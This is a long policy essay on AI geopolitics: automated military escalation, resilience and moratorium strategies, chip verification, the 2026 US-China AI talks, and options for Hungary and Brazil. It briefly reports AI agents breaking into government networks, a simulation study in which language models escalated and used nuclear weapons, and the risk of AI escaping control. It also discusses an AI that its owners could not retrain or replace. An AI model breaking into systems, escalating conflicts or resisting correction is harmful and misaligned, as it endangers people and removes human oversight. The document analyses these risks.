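A war could also begin without any government deciding to fight over AI. Suppose American and Chinese drones patrol the same waters, and each side lets its drones fire if they detect an attack. A Chinese drone turns sharply to avoid a ship, an American drone classifies the turn as an attack and fires, and nearby Chinese systems fire back. By the time commanders understand what has happened, both sides have lost ships.

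Each side may have good reasons to automate its military responses. A commander who expects the enemy to respond in seconds cannot wait ten minutes for permission, and the enemy faces the same pressure. This pressure is stronger when the two militaries are closely matched, because neither side can risk being slower. A country that is far behind may also automate if it fears that the leading country could destroy its command posts before anyone gave an order.

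Rare errors become likely over many encounters. If a system mistakes harmless behaviour for an attack once in 1,000 encounters, the chance of at least one mistake in 500 encounters is 39 percent (1 − 0.999^500). If people check every alarm and catch nine in ten of the mistakes, the chance falls to 5 percent. But people under pressure often trust the machine. In 2003, American crews operating the Patriot air-defence system in Iraq shot down a British and an American aircraft after the system wrongly identified them as threats.

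War games suggest that unintended escalation is possible. RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, describes a game in which several countries had widespread AI and autonomous weapons. The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. Players also changed how much freedom they gave their machines in order to signal resolve, so a government could make its forces more accident-prone by trying to look determined. A single game can show how escalation might happen but is little evidence of how often it would.

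For *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five language models make decisions as the leaders of eight invented countries. All five models at times escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Those models are far weaker than current ones, and no government is known to let a language model decide whether to go to war, so the study is better evidence that such systems need testing than of how they would behave now.

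AI could also slow a crisis down by quickly recognising false alarms, which would give leaders more time to think. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov had to rely on his own judgement when a satellite system reported incoming American missiles, and he correctly guessed that the report was false. Better analysis might have meant he didn't have to guess, provided that he had reason to trust the analysis.

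After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not run major operations by itself. As TechRadar notes, neither government has explained what counts as a major operation, how much human involvement is enough or how anyone would check compliance. An officer with two seconds to approve a machine's recommendation would be involved in the decision but might prevent very few mistakes.

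### Resilience instead of threats

Mazarr proposes a strategy he calls "Resilient Equilibrium" as an alternative to MAIM. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and to arrive in some fields much earlier than others. If so, neither country will face a single moment after which it is helpless. The main danger will be a growing number of separate incidents, such as terrorists using AI to design a pathogen or an AI system escaping control.

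He proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and that the United States show restraint in using new capabilities. The United States would also improve its intelligence on Chinese progress and on accidents, and keep investing in AI so that it did not fall far behind. Above all, it would make itself less vulnerable by dispersing and protecting its AI infrastructure, defending its networks and preparing society to cope with disruption.

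Resilience would help even if China broke its promise. A country that can absorb an attack has less need to strike first, and its rivals have less to gain by attacking it. The other parts are harder to combine. Chinese officials could see continued American investment as racing, and better American intelligence would involve more spying, which they might mistake for sabotage. Mazarr accepts that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to work.

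His plan is also weakest in the situation that MAIM's proponents fear most, in which AI improves in one sudden leap. Protecting data centres would then mainly help the leading country complete that leap. Mazarr replies that political leaders will probably notice that progress is gradual, and that neither government now behaves as if a decisive moment is near. That may be true for now, but it could change quickly if AI began to automate most AI research.

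Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose something similar for RAND. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons as they appeared, rather than try to win the race to AGI or slow it. A country that could survive whatever its rival invented would have less reason to panic about being second. The strategy was inspired by the changes that stabilised the nuclear rivalry during the Cold War.

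An advantage of Rideout is that it does not depend on a forecast of how AI will develop. But some ways of countering Chinese weapons, such as disabling the networks that control them, would look threatening to China. Because the strategy does not change the pace of AI development, it would also do little by itself to stop an American or Chinese laboratory from losing control of its own AI.

### When a moratorium would be rational

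In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use a model to argue that self-interest could make countries stop developing superintelligence, while many critics of a moratorium say it would make each country cheat. Two of the researchers work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

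In their model, a leader and a follower each choose to race or pause. A safe victory is worth 1, and a safe defeat is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. Loss of control costs both countries C, which can be far more than 1. A country that races gains 0.15 in capability over one that pauses, but if it wins, it has a 15 percent chance of causing a disaster. When both make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

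P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

where Δ is the size of its lead and σ measures how uncertain the outcome is.

A country will join a pause, if its rival is also pausing, when

C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × Q − 1

where Q is the chance that its rival would win if both made the same choice. It will pause even while its rival races when

C ≥ (0.85W / 0.15) × (e^(0.15/σ) − 1) × Q − 1.

If W is 1 and σ is 0.1, these conditions give the following results:

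| Size of the lead (Δ) | Both race | Both race or both pause | Only the leader pauses | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C below 1.6 | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | C above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | C below 2.8 | C from 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | C above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | C below 1.4 | Never | C from 1.4 to 3.6 | C above 3.6 |

Where either outcome is possible, each country will pause if it trusts the other to pause. When the countries are level, this holds over a wide range of disaster severity, so diplomacy could make a great difference. With a lead of 0.1, a disaster has to be worse before any moratorium is possible, because the follower is more tempted to overtake a leader that has paused. But that lead also halves how bad a disaster has to be for both countries to pause without trusting each other. With a lead of 0.2, the leader may pause while the follower keeps going.

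A pause is easier to agree on when the prize for winning is smaller. If W falls from 1 to 0.7, evenly matched countries can agree to pause once C reaches 0.8 instead of 1.6, so promises to share the benefits of AI could make a moratorium easier. More uncertainty about the outcome also helps, since a country gains less by racing if speed is unlikely to decide the winner.

The word "pause" is slightly misleading, because if both countries pause in the model, one of them still goes on to win, with no risk of disaster. The result therefore supports slower, perfectly safe development more directly than a lasting ban. The model also assumes a single decision, two countries and a risk that both understand. Roussel and colleagues suggest that a race over several stages might change the result, because a country could pause until the benefits of more safety no longer outweighed the danger of its rival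 getting ahead.

They argue that governments increasingly see losing control of AI as damaging, citing polls, expert warnings and a series of official actions since 2023. Some of this evidence is weaker now. Trump revoked one of their examples, Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, on his first day back in office. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 are better evidence for their view, since Trump began discussing shared limits with China only afterwards.

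### Checking that the other side has stopped

Any moratorium would need a way for each country to verify that the other was keeping its promise. Even imperfect checks could help. In an earlier example, a country would hold back only if it was more than 80 percent sure that its rival was doing the same. Suppose it is 70 percent sure, and then runs an inspection that would catch a cheating rival 60 percent of the time and would never accuse an honest one. If the inspection finds nothing, the country's confidence should rise to about 85 percent (0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4)), so it would hold back.

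Chips are the easiest thing to check, because few companies make the best ones and large training runs need enormous numbers of them. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposes that chips occasionally save a record of the model they are training. Inspectors would check whether the records from a sample of chips matched the training the developer had declared. If 1 percent of a country's chips were doing forbidden work, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95 percent of the time (1 − 0.99^300).

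Random checks work only on chips that inspectors know about. A country could hide chips before an agreement began, or make some in a secret factory. As software improves, a forbidden training run would need fewer chips and be easier to conceal. Inspectors who learned enough to catch a cheater might also learn commercial or military secrets.

These problems are serious, but the United States and the Soviet Union solved comparable ones during the Cold War. Under the 1987 treaty that banned their intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's bases and watched the gates of missile factories. Delaney recommends research on verification whether or not one favors MAIM, because a balance based on threats would also be unstable if either side could build superintelligence in secret.

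### The US-China talks of 2026

The two governments' talks are much more modest than a moratorium. They held their first AI dialogue under the current arrangement during trade negotiations in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led it. At the end of Xi's visit to Washington later that month, the governments agreed to continue the dialogue in November and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

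A US-China channel for AI incidents could be useful if an AI agent broke into a foreign network and its government wanted to explain that nobody had ordered the break-in. But the governments would first have to find out about the incident. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would need to make their companies report serious incidents, and then agree which incidents to report to each other. The channel would probably also need dedicated technical staff. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, proposes sending the most serious cases, such as those affecting nuclear command systems, quickly to the two countries' leaders.

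For a crisis channel to work, the other side also has to answer, and the caller has to believe what it says. When an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A government that had launched a deliberate cyberattack could use the channel to call it an accident, so such a claim would be more convincing with technical evidence.

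Chinese participants hoped to make the arrangement more specific in November. According to *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, published by Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to Chinese state media, they wanted a common scale for AI risks and rules on what to report, how quickly, and what should happen if a country failed to report. They also wanted more countries to have a voice. Bessent expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Shared tests might help correct mistaken beliefs about who is ahead, although each side would have a reason to leave out its best models.

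At the Shenzhen summit on 19 November, Xi called for closer communication on AI risks. Trump announced afterwards that the two had agreed on "joint guardrails", but gave no details. The new chip restrictions took effect on the day of the summit, so the governments were cooperating on safety while competing over hardware.

The two sides set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. It is unconfirmed whether the meeting took place or produced anything. Three days before the planned date, Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the governments should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

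Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. He also says Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to talk. If so, a shrinking lead could make the talks harder to continue while making developers in both countries more tempted to cut corners.

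## What countries without a lead have at stake: Hungary and Brazil as examples

The United States and China are negotiating over a technology that will affect about 190 other countries, none of which is taking part in the talks. In June 2026 Celso Amorim, foreign-policy adviser to Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, described Latin America and Europe as bystanders. Brazil and Hungary are both middle powers, meaning countries that have some international influence but do not build leading frontier models themselves. Brazil qualifies because of its size, with more than 210 million people and South America's largest economy. Hungary has fewer than ten million people, and most of its influence comes from its votes in the European Union and NATO.

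### How a lead elsewhere reaches other countries

A country can lose income to foreign AI even if it hardly uses AI itself. In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, points out that competitors who use AI well can undercut the country's exports.

Tax revenue can also move abroad. Many offices in Budapest do accounting and IT support for foreign companies. Suppose one office spends 100 on staff, and the Hungarian state collects 40 of that in income tax and social contributions. If the foreign owner replaces the staff with an American AI service that costs 20, the owner saves 80, the American company earns 20, and Hungary loses 40 in taxes until the workers find other jobs. Brazil is less exposed to this because its main exports include soybeans, iron ore and oil, which software cannot replace.

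A poorer country also has less bargaining power. In 2025 Trump raised tariffs on many Brazilian goods to 50 percent, partly because Brazil was prosecuting its former president Jair Bolsonaro. Brazil could refuse to drop the case because only about 12 percent of its exports went to the United States. Trump later removed the extra tariffs from coffee and beef. If AI made the United States a much larger part of the world economy, Brazil would have fewer alternative customers and find it harder to refuse such demands.

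American companies and officials can withhold the technology itself. According to Leicht, no foreign company or government was among the first users of Anthropic's Mythos in April 2026, and by late May a few American companies had a two-month head start. In June the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreigners from two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) recounts that Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the order. A Hungarian hospital that relied on Fable 5 would have lost access with no chance to appeal.

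A war between the great powers could draw in Hungary and Brazil through their defence treaties. Hungary belongs to NATO, whose treaty covers attacks on members' territory in Europe or North America. If China struck a data centre in Virginia, Hungary would have to help the United States, although it could decide what help to give. An attack on American ships near Taiwan would create no such duty. Brazil belongs to the 1947 Rio Treaty, which has a similar clause for the Americas but cannot require a member to use force without its consent. A war would also damage both economies, because China buys more than a quarter of Brazil's exports and Hungarian factories depend on Chinese parts.

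Accidents can cross borders too. OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government health portal in 2026, although Australia had no part in building them. The EU's AI Act gives Hungary some protection. Developers that offer the most powerful general-purpose models in the EU must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, and the European Commission can fine them up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover. But an American laboratory could lose control of a model during training, before any European regulator had tested it. Brazil's Senate passed an AI bill in December 2024, but its market is smaller than the EU's, so a foreign developer would lose less by leaving.

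Countries without a lead may also have little say in arrangements that last for generations. In 1944 President Franklin Roosevelt suggested giving Brazil a permanent seat on the UN Security Council. British and Soviet officials objected, and Brazil is still asking for a seat more than 80 years later. Hungary had even less say in 1920, when the victors of the First World War took about two-thirds of its territory. If a lead in AI allowed one country to lock in new global rules, countries that missed the founding negotiations might never be able to change them.

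### Leicht's permanent periphery

Leicht thinks countries without frontier AI could become a "permanent periphery", comfortable but powerless. He assumes, without trying to prove it, that AI will keep improving, perhaps faster than now, that American developers will collect most of the economic gains, and that power will go to whoever can use the best AI most effectively.

He then argues that foreigners will not be able to count on buying the best models. Developers worry about distillation and misuse, and they may not have enough compute for everyone. They can ease all three problems by serving trusted customers first, and American customers before others. Unlike Americans, Hungarians and Brazilians who lose their jobs to AI cannot vote for a government that taxes the AI companies.

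People on the periphery would not necessarily become poorer. Suppose that for 25 years a middle power's economy grows by 2 percent a year and the leader's grows by 10 percent a year. The middle power's output rises by 64 percent, but if its economy started at a tenth the size of the leader's, it ends at 1.5 percent. Leicht compares such a country to one that kept improving its sailing ships during the Industrial Revolution and later met steamships in battle.

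Leicht expects some governments to choose this path by mistake. A government that fears dependence might force its companies to use weaker domestic AI. Those companies would become less competitive, so the government would have to protect them too, and then their suppliers. Taiwan and South Korea protected young industries and later returned to world markets, but they were growing faster than the countries they had to compete with. He doubts that ageing middle powers could do the same against economies whose growth AI was speeding up.

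The argument depends heavily on whether a delay of a few months matters. It could matter a great deal in cyberattacks or financial trading, where AI systems compete directly and the second-best one loses. It matters less in manufacturing. In the interview *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* (2026), Leicht concedes that a few months' lead in research may not count for much if a product takes 24 months to reach the market. A two-month lead is a twelfth of that time, but it would be half if automated factories cut the time to four months.

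The growth rates are just as uncertain. Under most of the economists' forecasts discussed earlier, a leader would pull ahead slowly, and middle powers would have decades to adapt. Leicht's conclusion follows if AI causes explosive growth and the leader restricts access to it. But a country that prepared only for that case could give up a lot for protection it did not need.

### What diffusion and open models change

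Open-weight models are the best reason to doubt that countries on the periphery would stay there permanently. The most capable ones are only months behind closed models, and nobody can take back a model once a user has downloaded it. The governments of Hungary and Brazil could both afford the 64 or more chips needed to run a model like Kimi K3.

However, a downloaded model does not improve by itself. Leicht expects the lag to grow because Chinese developers are short of compute and seem to be moving away from open releases. If the releases stopped and progress continued at its recent pace, a country that kept today's best open model would fall another 28 points behind on Epoch AI's index in two years, which is as large as the gap between GPT-4 and Gemini 3 Pro. Open models can protect a country against a sudden loss of access, but only for a year or two.

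Davidson's essay for Forethought gives another reason for hope. If AI companies compete for customers, the owners of factories outside the leading country may keep much of the gain, as in his German example. This would help a country whose own citizens and companies own its factories, but it would help Hungary less, because German, South Korean and Chinese companies own many of its largest plants.

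Leicht and Ball (2026) conclude in *The Race Worth Winning* that middle powers can still compete, and even lead, in adapting AI to their governments and economies. This fits Ding's view that spreading a technology matters more than inventing it. Leicht recommends the Danish approach to jobs, in which employers can dismiss workers easily but the state pays those workers generous unemployment benefits and retrains them. This approach would be useful whether AI progress is fast or slow, but it costs public money, and a country would still need access to good models.

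### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration tried to limit almost every country's access to AI chips. Its AI Diffusion Rule sorted the world into three tiers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, listed the top tier in *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025) as the United States and 18 allies and partners, including ten members of the EU. The bottom tier consisted of Macau and countries under an American arms embargo, such as China and Russia. Hungary and Brazil were in neither group, so they were in the middle tier, where Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) places every remaining country.

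Each middle-tier country had a limit of 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP) for 2025 to 2027. A chip's TPP is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The limit equalled about 50,000 H100s (790,000,000 / 15,800). American officials would normally approve licences up to the limit and refuse them beyond it, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*.

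A government could double its limit by signing a security agreement with the United States, under the terms in the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). BIS reserved a paragraph of its list for countries that gave such assurances but never named any.

The rule's exemption for the top tier did not cover companies headquartered outside it, according to eCFR's *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)*, so a Hungarian company could not have used the exemption by building its data centre in Germany. But companies from top-tier countries could apply for a special authorisation, and their chips would not have counted towards the host country's limit, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). With that authorisation, Microsoft could have put more chips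 in Hungary than Hungarian companies could have bought.

The limit of 50,000 advanced chips would have had little immediate effect on Hungary, which had far fewer. It could have mattered more to Brazil, which wants to host large data centres. With their servers and cooling, 50,000 H100s use roughly 70 megawatts, and companies now plan single sites several times that size. For Hungary, the political message was worse than the limit, because the United States had ranked Hungary, a NATO ally, below some of its EU neighbours and in the same tier as countries with no American alliance.

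The limits never took effect. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but that month, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Most of the rule stayed in the federal regulations until 19 November 2026, when the rule on Chinese companies' use of foreign data centres removed it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026).

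### The rule that replaced it

Under the new rule, buyers in Brazil need a licence for advanced American AI chips, but ordinary buyers in Hungary do not. Before the rule, about 40 countries needed licences, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Morrison Foerster explains that the rule restores these requirements for three groups of countries that American officials consider security risks, and adds Brazil and four Asian countries. Hungary is in none of the three groups. BIS can add more countries later, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

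The American government says that Brazil and the other four pose an unusually high risk of letting chips reach China. BIS will judge each Brazilian application partly on how well Brazil enforces its own export controls and how much it cooperates, according to Correio Braziliense's *EUA impõem restrições à exportação de chips de IA para o Brasil* (2026). The United States could punish a country that tolerated evasion by restricting its imports or its access to other chips.

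Another part of the rule applies everywhere, including Hungary. Suppliers need an American licence to send advanced chips to a data centre that will provide more than 12 million TPP (about 760 H100s) to companies with Chinese owners. If the Hungarian subsidiary of the Chinese carmaker BYD wanted to rent 1,000 H100s in Budapest to train driving software, the data centre's supplier would need a licence.

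The exemption for American companies gives them an advantage, as the Diffusion Rule would have. Amazon, Microsoft and Google can bring chips to their Brazilian data centres if the supplier sends monthly reports to Washington, while a Brazilian cloud company has to apply each time. The Brazilian software association ABES complains that this distorts competition, according to Exame's *Por que o Brasil entrou na lista dos EUA* (2026). Brazil may therefore end up with many AI chips on its territory but little control over them.

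### Hungary

Hungary can do little about AI on its own, but it can block some EU decisions. The EU passed the AI Act by a qualified majority, so Hungary had no veto over it. Decisions on foreign policy, taxation and the EU's long-term budget, however, require every member's consent. Brookings points out that money for a large European AI programme would probably depend on such unanimous decisions. Hungary could therefore ask for something in return for its vote on the 2028 to 2034 budget.

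Viktor Orbán, prime minister from 2010 to 2026, used the veto in this way. In December 2023 he blocked a €50 billion aid package for Ukraine, then accepted it seven weeks later. The day before he blocked it, the European Commission had released about €10 billion of EU money it had withheld from Hungary over the independence of its courts. The Commission denied any connection. But it continued to withhold billions more, and Hungary permanently lost about €1 billion at the end of 2024. A small country that uses its veto often may get some concessions but lose the goodwill it needs to get others.

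Orbán also courted Chinese investors. The Rhodium Group and the Mercator Institute for China Studies estimated in *Dwindling Investments Become More Concentrated* (2024) that Hungary received 44 percent of all Chinese direct investment in Europe in 2023. The battery maker CATL is building a €7.3 billion plant in Debrecen, and BYD chose Szeged for its first European car factory. These plants bring jobs and tax revenue, but in a conflict between the United States and China, the United States might press Hungary to restrict them, and China might cut off their supply of parts.

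Hungary's computing power is modest. Its main public supercomputer, Komondor, opened in Debrecen in 2023 and runs at about 5 petaflops, or 5 million billion calculations per second. Hungarian researchers depend on the EU's shared network of supercomputers for larger machines. The government's national AI strategy, adopted in 2020 and later revised, concentrates on skills, research and the use of AI, which is realistic for a country that cannot afford to build frontier models.

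Péter Magyar, who became prime minister after defeating Orbán in the April 2026 election, campaigned on repairing relations with the EU and NATO and recovering the withheld money. This makes it easier for Hungary to join European projects but makes its threats to veto them less believable, so it may have traded some bargaining power for trust. Magyar did not promise to close the Chinese plants, and closing them would be expensive. His government still has to decide how much Chinese technology to accept in power grids, telecommunications and other critical systems.

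### Brazil

Brazil has more to offer an AI developer. Nearly 90% of its electricity comes from renewable sources, mainly hydropower, wind and solar. It has about a fifth of the world's known rare-earth reserves, the second-largest share after China's, and it produces about 90% of the world's niobium, a metal that strengthens steel. Its federal AI plan for 2024 to 2028 sets aside 23 billion reais (about $4 billion) and aims for one of the world's five most powerful supercomputers. In September 2025 the government introduced Redata, which suspends federal taxes on data-centre equipment for companies that meet conditions such as using clean power.

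The new American rule could affect both the purchase of the federal supercomputer and the private data centres that Redata encourages (Queiroz, 2026, *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil por suspeita de desvio à China*). Exame reports that the Brazilian government has set up a task force to measure the effects.

Brazil also hopes to sell computing to foreign customers, including Chinese ones. Souza's *Data center no Brasil* gives the example of a data centre in the state of Ceará for ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. The American rule exempts systems that only recommend products or posts, so ByteDance could use advanced chips there to choose videos for TikTok users. But it would need an American licence to use more than about 760 H100s' worth of computing for models that generate text or video.

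Brazil has long tried to keep good relations with both powers. China is its largest customer, but American companies run much of its cloud computing. Brazil was a founding member of BRICS, a group of large non-Western economies that includes China, Russia and India. When Brazil chaired the group in 2025, the members called for the United Nations to lead AI governance. A year later Brazil helped found WAICO, the Chinese-led AI organisation. Membership gives Brazil a say in one set of AI rules, but may make it harder to join American initiatives.

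### Trading support for guarantees

Researchers have proposed several strategies for countries in this position. The table gives a rough judgement of how well each would suit Hungary and Brazil.

| Strategy | Hungary | Brazil | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade support for guarantees | Mostly through the EU and NATO | Possible, with power and minerals | Reliance on the leader's promises |
| Hold part of the supply chain | Weak, since foreigners own key plants | Promising but undeveloped | Years of investment |
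| Pool resources | Open, through the EU | Mostly closed for now | Money and national control |
| Hedge between suppliers | Increasingly difficult | Closest to current policy | Distrust from both powers |
| Press jointly for limits | Through the EU | Open, with useful experience | Little effect unless both powers agree |

Davidson proposes that middle powers exploit the United States' need for allies to beat China. They would supply chips, host data centres, invest in American AI companies and support American foreign policy. In return, they would demand the same commercial access to frontier models as American companies get, and comparable access for their armed forces. If the United States refused, they would turn to China, which Davidson considers their only credible alternative.

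The plan has a commitment problem. Suppose an ally supplies chipmaking machines worth 10 a year to the United States, which could gain 3 a year by cutting off the ally's access to AI. The United States keeps the deal because it would lose 10 to gain 3. If AI then helps American engineers build their own machines, the ally's supplies may be worth only 2. The United States would then gain by breaking its promise, just when the ally most needs the guarantee.

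Davidson suggests two ways to make the promise last. Allies could demand the means to destroy American data centres if the United States cut them off, which would create the same dangers as MAIM. Or the United States could build its superintelligence to refuse any order to attack or subjugate its allies. This would work only if Americans could not retrain or replace the AI, so they would permanently give up control of their own armed forces. Davidson admits this might seem insane to them. He thinks allies should start with smaller requests, such as the right to see what instructions the US government gives its most powerful AI systems.

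Leicht would rather have governments make deals with AI companies, which need electricity and building sites. A company that had paid for a data centre in Europe would lobby Washington to keep it useful. That might help in a long dispute, but it didn't prevent the sudden suspension of Fable 5. Trump's opposition to American data centres abroad is another obstacle.

Hungary has little that the United States needs for AI, so it would probably gain more from a guarantee for the whole EU than from one of its own. A bilateral favour can also depend on personal relations. In November 2025, after Orbán visited Trump, the United States exempted Hungary from sanctions on Russian energy, and a White House official said the exemption would last one year. Brazil has more to trade. *US Rule Targets AI Chip Shipments to Brazil* (Vargas, 2026) mentions a Brazilian offer of minerals for chips. Such a deal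 would align Brazil more closely with the United States, which could offend China.

### Holding a part of the supply chain

A country that supplies something essential depends less on promises. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends specialising in one part of the AI supply chain as one of four approaches. The clearest example is the Dutch company ASML, which builds chipmaking machines. Leicht also sees opportunities in the work that follows the AI's, because someone still has to test and manufacture a medicine that a model designs. In *A Roadmap For AI Middle Powers*, he adds that a country with no profitable industry that uses AI may be too small a market to interest developers.

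Foreign companies own most of Hungary's battery factories. CATL could move production elsewhere, and the Hungarian government could not threaten to withhold batteries without harming its own workers and the German carmakers that buy them. Leicht urges governments to screen foreign purchases of advanced factories before the factories' value becomes obvious. Hungary could still screen new investments, and could require foreign owners to train local engineers or buy from local suppliers, though some investors would then go elsewhere.

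Brazil has a near-monopoly on niobium, but withholding it would hardly slow AI development because most niobium goes into steel. Rare earths matter more to chipmaking equipment and robots, but Brazil mines very little of its reserves, and China refines most of the world's supply. To gain real leverage, Brazil would need refineries, which take years to build and can pollute heavily. Its clean electricity is available sooner and attracts investment, but it doesn't make Brazil indispensable because developers can buy electricity in other countries.

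### Pooling resources

The most ambitious proposal is for middle powers to build a frontier model together. Leicht estimates that this would cost about $500 billion over four years, plus $100 billion for every six months of delay, and require about three million advanced Nvidia chips. His ideal coalition is the EU, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, South Korea and Japan. Their combined output is roughly $35 trillion a year, so the project would take about 0.36 percent of it annually. Hungary's share, in proportion to its output, would be somewhat under $1 billion a year. Brazil is not in the coalition, but if it joined on the same terms, it would owe about $8 billion a year, twice what its national AI plan provides over four years.

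Leicht doubts that the coalition will build a jointly owned model. The United States could withhold the chips and coding assistants that the project would need at the start, or retaliate by imposing tariffs and sharing less intelligence. The coalition could threaten in turn to withhold Dutch chipmaking machines and South Korean memory. Leicht still calls a jointly owned model the only real protection if the frontier matters as much as he fears. He is much more favourable to independence here than in *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, though there he objects mainly to weak national champions behind protective barriers.

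Brookings proposes a cheaper approach called modular sovereignty. Europe, Japan and South Korea would share large training runs, computing centres and data, while each country would control how it used the results. They would concentrate on AI for hospitals, railways, power grids and similar systems, where buyers may care more about trust and legal control than about price. Public authorities in the EU spend about €2 trillion a year on goods and services. Committing 1 percent of that to shared projects would provide €20 billion a year, twice the public money on offer for the EU's planned AI gigafactories.

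Binding purchases are attractive because governments would mostly redirect money they already spend, but they might have to buy worse or more expensive products for years. The planned projects are also slow and still depend on American hardware. Japan's Noetra, which Brookings wants to build on, does not expect its main robotics model until around 2030 and plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips.

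Hungary could join through the EU and would probably receive more than it could build alone. But Brookings proposes decisions by supermajority, so Hungary would have to do without the veto that gives it influence elsewhere. Brookings doesn't list Brazil among the first members or the possible later ones. Brazil could try to pool resources with its neighbours or within BRICS, but China has by far the strongest AI in BRICS, so pooling within BRICS would replace one dependence with another.

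Davidson, who lives in Britain and admits his bias, thinks a stronger group of middle powers would leave the world less vulnerable to a failure of American democracy. But he also warns that more centres of power could lead to more wars and make it harder to control the AI race and to keep AI-designed biological weapons out of dangerous hands.

### Hedging between suppliers

A country can also avoid relying too much on any one supplier. Brookings recommends buying from several suppliers, keeping software easy to move between them, stockpiling chips and maintaining open-weight models as a backup. A Brazilian bank might use an American model on an American cloud but test a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines every few months. If it lost access to the American model, it could switch to the Chinese one in days. The bank would have to pay for two systems and a staff able to run both.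 A large bank could afford this, but perhaps a small town could not.

The superpowers may not let other countries hedge politically. The White House's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025) made worldwide adoption of American AI an official goal, which gives buyers some bargaining power. But a draft State Department letter from summer 2026 says that members of Pax Silica, an American-led group for AI supply chains, cannot also belong to "duplicative initiatives" with conflicting expectations. Brookings thinks the letter is aimed at WAICO but could also apply to independent projects by middle powers. It is unclear whether American officials sent it.

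If they enforced that policy, Brazil might have to choose between WAICO and American initiatives. Kazakhstan has joined both, so countries do not yet have to choose. Under Orbán, Hungary hedged by combining NATO membership with Chinese investment, but it now has less room to do so. The EU joined Pax Silica in June 2026, and the new chip rule requires Hungarian data centres to check whether their customers have Chinese owners. Hungary can still use Chinese open-weight models where security matters little and insist on European or American suppliers for everything else.

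Hedging works best while the United States and China are close in AI and both want customers. If one pulled far ahead, the other would become a poor substitute, and threatening to switch would no longer be effective. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* predicts an extreme version of this, in which access to AI outweighs every other source of power and the leader's advantage only grows once AI has automated most AI research. Hedging would then only postpone dependence, and middle powers would have to act before the gap opened.

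### Pressing jointly for limits

Middle powers could use their remaining influence to slow the race. A limit that both superpowers accepted would reduce the risks of war, accidents and permanent domination, while a guarantee of access protects against only some of these. Davidson thinks middle powers should demand a slowdown if the United States seems about to become globally dominant, but expects the United States to refuse if it thinks it can keep control of its AI.

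Leicht is more pessimistic. He argues that an equal slowdown would hurt the United States more than China, because the American economy has bet more heavily on frontier AI, and would give China time to improve its chips. He considers a ban on superintelligence too vague to enforce. He thinks a narrower limit on closed loops in which AI improves itself without human involvement is more promising, because governments could not supervise such loops anyway.

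Brazil has useful experience with arms control and inspections. It helped negotiate the 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons in Latin America, and all five recognised nuclear powers eventually promised not to use nuclear weapons against its members. In 1991 Brazil and Argentina, which had both run secret nuclear programmes, set up a joint agency to inspect each other's nuclear material. Brazil could offer to host similar checks on its data centres, which might also help persuade American officials that its chips were not reaching China. Foreign inspectors would learn something about Brazilian companies, and Brazil would have to pay for the checks itself or pass the costs on to customers.

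Hungary would have to work mainly through the EU, where it could support a common position or block one. The EU can offer access to 450 million consumers, and its AI Act already gives it a legal basis for demanding risk assessments. Hungary and Brazil would both be asking for restraint from governments that can ignore them. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a treaty that bans nuclear weapons. Brazil signed it the day it opened for signature, Hungary did not take part, and no country with nuclear weapons has joined.
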